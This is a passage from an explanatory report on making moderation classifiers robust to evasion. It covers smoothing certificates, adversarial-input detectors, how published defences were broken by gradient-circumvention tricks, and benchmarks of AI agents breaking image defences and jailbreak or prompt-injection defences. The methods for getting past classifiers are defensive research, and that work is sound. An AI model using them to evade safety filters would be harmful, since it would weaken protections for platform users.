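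An R of 0.32 allows only a small change. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it comes to about a fifth of one brightness level each, or about one and a half levels for a thumbnail. Stronger noise would raise R if the vote stayed the same, but it also degrades the picture and makes the votes less reliable. Cropping or rotating a picture changes it by far more than R, so the guarantee doesn't cover the edits that spammers use most. The guarantee also takes 10,000 runs of the classifier per picture, and it means only that the label won't change, not that the label was right.

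### The same idea for text

Text has no small numerical shifts, but a program can hide words at random. Suppose it keeps 4 random words of a 40-word message, hides the rest, classifies what is left, and repeats this thousands of times. If a spammer has replaced 3 of the 40 words, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

(36 × 35 × 34) / (40 × 39 × 38) = 0.72

The other 28% of samples contain at least one replaced word, and in the worst case all of their votes change. If "spam" had 80% of the vote, it keeps at least 52%, so the message stays blocked whatever the three new words are. With four replaced words, "spam" is guaranteed only 44%, which is not enough to ensure that the message stays blocked.

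Four words out of 40 may be too few to recognise a loan scam, so the 80% in this example is optimistic for many messages. Keeping more words would help the classifier but weaken the guarantee. If the program kept 20 words, only 12% of samples would avoid all three replacements.

Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu proposed another version in 2020. It classifies many copies of a text, each with words randomly replaced by synonyms from a fixed list, and takes the majority label. Its guarantee covers combinations of swaps from that list, including those that TextFooler would find if it used the same list.

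Neither version covers a free paraphrase. A rewritten message may share almost no words with the original, in which case nearly every sample contains a changed word and the guaranteed share drops to zero. The synonym list doesn't help, because a paraphrase also changes the number and order of the words. A guarantee needs a precise definition of the allowed changes, and nobody has one for "any text with the same meaning".

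### Detecting that someone altered the input

A platform may not need to label an altered item correctly if it can detect the alteration. Some alterations are easy to detect, such as an invisible character inside "funding", which is strong evidence by itself and which text normalisation can remove. Calculated pixel changes and swapped words are harder to detect.

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look for words that affect a text's representation more than they should. Their program uses the classifier's gradients to rank the words by importance. It then hides each of the top 20 in turn, measures how much the representation changes, and passes the measurements to a small neural network trained to recognise altered texts. Hiding one of the top words changed the representation about twice as much in altered texts as in ordinary ones.

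They tested this on reviews and news articles, half of them altered, with two classifiers and three attacks. Accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% and averaged 88.5%. All five results below 85% came from BERT-Attack, whose replacements fit the context better than TextFooler's.

The detector usually worked on attacks missing from its training data. But when Tuck and Verma trained it only on character changes and tested it on BERT-Attack's word swaps, its F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65. The altered texts in these tests only had to fool the classifier. An adaptive attack would look for swaps that fool both the classifier and the detector, and a paraphrase may contain no single odd word for the detector to find.

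Image detectors also struggle with changes they were not trained on. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested detectors of adversarial patches, which are small, printed-looking areas designed to mislead a classifier, on patches absent from their training data. A vision transformer generalised best. The patches also worked well against classifiers that were not used to make them, cutting one network's accuracy from 78.3% to 46.5%.

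In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Florian Tramèr proved that, in general, detecting pictures altered by small changes is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. He showed how to turn a good detector into a good classifier. Suppose a detector never accepts a wrongly labelled picture made by changing an original by up to 16 levels. A program could then classify a suspicious picture by searching every picture within 8 levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and returning that picture's label.

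If someone made the suspicious picture by changing an original by up to 8 levels, the search must succeed, because the original is in range and the detector accepts it. Any picture the program finds is within 16 levels of the original (8 + 8), and the detector rejects pictures in that range that have the wrong label. The program therefore returns the right label for every change of up to 8 levels.

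Nobody could run this search, because there are far too many pictures in range, but the proof is still a useful check on published claims. A detector that handled 16-level changes on 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures would imply a classifier that handles 8-level changes about equally often, while the best known classifier does so on 75%. Tramèr found that the claims for most of the published detectors he examined were that strong, so mistakes in testing are a more likely explanation than breakthroughs. The result applies to all changes within a given distance, so it doesn't rule out reliable detectors for a particular trick, such as invisible characters.

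### What happened when others tested the defences

Many defences that did well in their developers' tests failed when others attacked them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading conference, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with white-box access but had no mathematical proof. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, which blocks the standard attack without removing the weakness. Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and the other partly.

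Some of the defences cleaned the picture with a step such as rounding before classifying it. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. But the cleaned picture looks almost like the original, so an attacker can run the cleaning step normally and leave it out when calculating the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Other defences changed the picture at random before classifying it. Against these, the attacker averages the gradient over many random versions and finds a change that works on most of them.

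The six defences kept 0% to 9% accuracy under these attacks, measured without the adversarial training that some of them added. The seventh kept 55% on handwritten digits. The other two defences didn't rely on useless gradients. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% on CIFAR-10, and a variant of it kept 15%, even though the test allowed smaller changes to the images.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is flawed, which can be spotted without designing a new one. One is that a single gradient step works better than many. Another is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one, as when Square Attack outdid a gradient attack on an adversarially trained digit classifier. A third is that an attack allowed to change pictures without limit still fails on some of them, even though it could turn every picture plain grey.

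AutoAttack later made such tests routine. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein used it in 2020 to re-test 49 defences. All but one scored lower than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30. But Talluri cites a newer attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so some scores on the leaderboard are probably too high.

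Several recent defences use an image generator to redraw the picture and so remove the perturbation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 60.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for DiffPure, one of these defences, against a kind of perturbation it wasn't tuned for. But according to Talluri, a 2025 study found that defences of this type collapse once the attacker calculates the gradient through the generator correctly and tries enough random draws. A second team confirmed this independently.

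Malik and colleagues found that randomly transforming each picture raised LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of adversarially trained models. Their attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. The defense may be weaker against an attacker who knows about them and can use the standard method of averaging over random versions. Keeping the transformations secret may still help against people who lack the patience to work them out.

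Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence they target, also got past 12 language-model defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

### AI agents that break defences

Testing a defence properly takes an expert days or weeks, which is partly why weak ones survive. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI agents can do this work. An agent receives the code of an image defence and 1,000 pictures, and must return the pictures altered within the usual limits. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

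The benchmark contains 51 defences taken from real research code and 24 that Google had rewritten as clean exercises for students.

| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. The exercises are therefore a poor measure of how well an agent copes with real code, which is often old and poorly documented.

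In an earlier version of their paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) recorded where agents got stuck. The best agent then, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and calculated gradients for 22. It made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. Most failures were therefore software problems that came before the attack itself. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for one outdated programming library. When the gradients were misleading, the agents never found a fix, although Athalye and colleagues had published several in 2018.

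An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, a developer could attack every new version of a classifier before releasing it, and anyone else with the weights could attack it too.

These results are from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. In *Claudini* (2026), agents built on leading models designed white-box attacks on language models that beat all of the more than 30 existing methods tested. The tests covered jailbreaks and hidden instructions, not image defences, but inventing a better attack is harder than applying a known one. Current agents could therefore probably do much better than 37%.

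### Adding a different check

A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that an evasion that works on one model tends to work on others with a similar structure, so combining several classifiers of the same design adds little protection.

EvoHarmBench gives a rough idea of the benefit of combining models from different companies. Only about half of the posts rewritten to evade GPT-5.5 got past Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their meaning intact, so a platform that blocked whatever either model flagged would have let through at most about half. But an attacker who could query both models would rewrite the posts to evade both.

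Evidence from attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads also favours layered defences. In Anthropic's figures, reported in VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, the model alone stopped 96% of these attacks, and extra safeguards raised this to 99.4%. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against the same kind of attack with an adaptive attacker. Some still gave protection, especially those that secure the system around the model.

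Each added check also produces false positives, which add up quickly on a large platform. Suppose users publish 100 million posts a day, of which 100,000 are harmful. Stricter rules raise the share of harmful posts caught from 80% to 90%, but they also raise the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts blocked per day | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| Harmless posts blocked per day | 99,900 | 299,700 |
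| Share of blocks that are wrong | 56% | 77% |
| Reviewers needed to check every block | 375 | 812 |

The false positive rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points, but the platform now wrongly blocks about 200,000 more posts a day to catch 10,000 more harmful ones. The last row assumes that a reviewer checks one post a minute for eight hours. A detector of altered text that is right 88.5% of the time is not accurate enough to block posts by itself at this scale, but it could help choose which posts people review.

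### People, delays and accounts

Human reviewers can help catch evasions because an evasion usually has to remain readable. In Yang and colleagues' study, people recognised most of the altered texts that moderation systems missed. But a successful evasion gets a low score, so a platform that sends only borderline posts to review will miss it. User reports fill part of this gap, as they did for the original posts in EvoHarmBench.

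Delaying a classifier's decisions slows trial and error. If each decision takes an hour and each attempt depends on the last, 1,000 attempts take about six weeks. Ten attempts take only ten hours, so a delay does little against a language model that needs only a few tries, and nothing against an evasion prepared entirely on a surrogate model. While a decision is pending, the platform must also either leave harmful posts up or hold back harmless ones.

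Account signals make every attempt at evasion harder. Tracking similar queries can expose someone searching for a version that gets past the classifier, and Facebook's layered system checks accounts and behaviour before it examines content. OpenAI describes a similar system for GPT-5.6, with real-time checks, monitoring, and access that depends on trust and risk, though this is the company's description rather than a measurement of how well the system works. Spammers respond by hijacking legitimate users' accounts, as those in *Stealthy Porn* did, so an account's long and honest history is weaker evidence of legitimate use than it seems.

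### Retraining

There is direct evidence that regular retraining helps when the new training data includes evasions. Lowd and Meek's spam filters and Wang and colleagues' image system both recovered much of their accuracy this way. But retraining on ordinary examples barely helped Jian and colleagues' small moderation models.

How quickly a platform retrains its classifier matters as much as how well. Spammers can profit from an evasion pattern until the updated classifier is running, so daily updates leave them far less time than quarterly ones. Reported posts can supply fresh examples, as long as each update also includes harmless messages from the same period.
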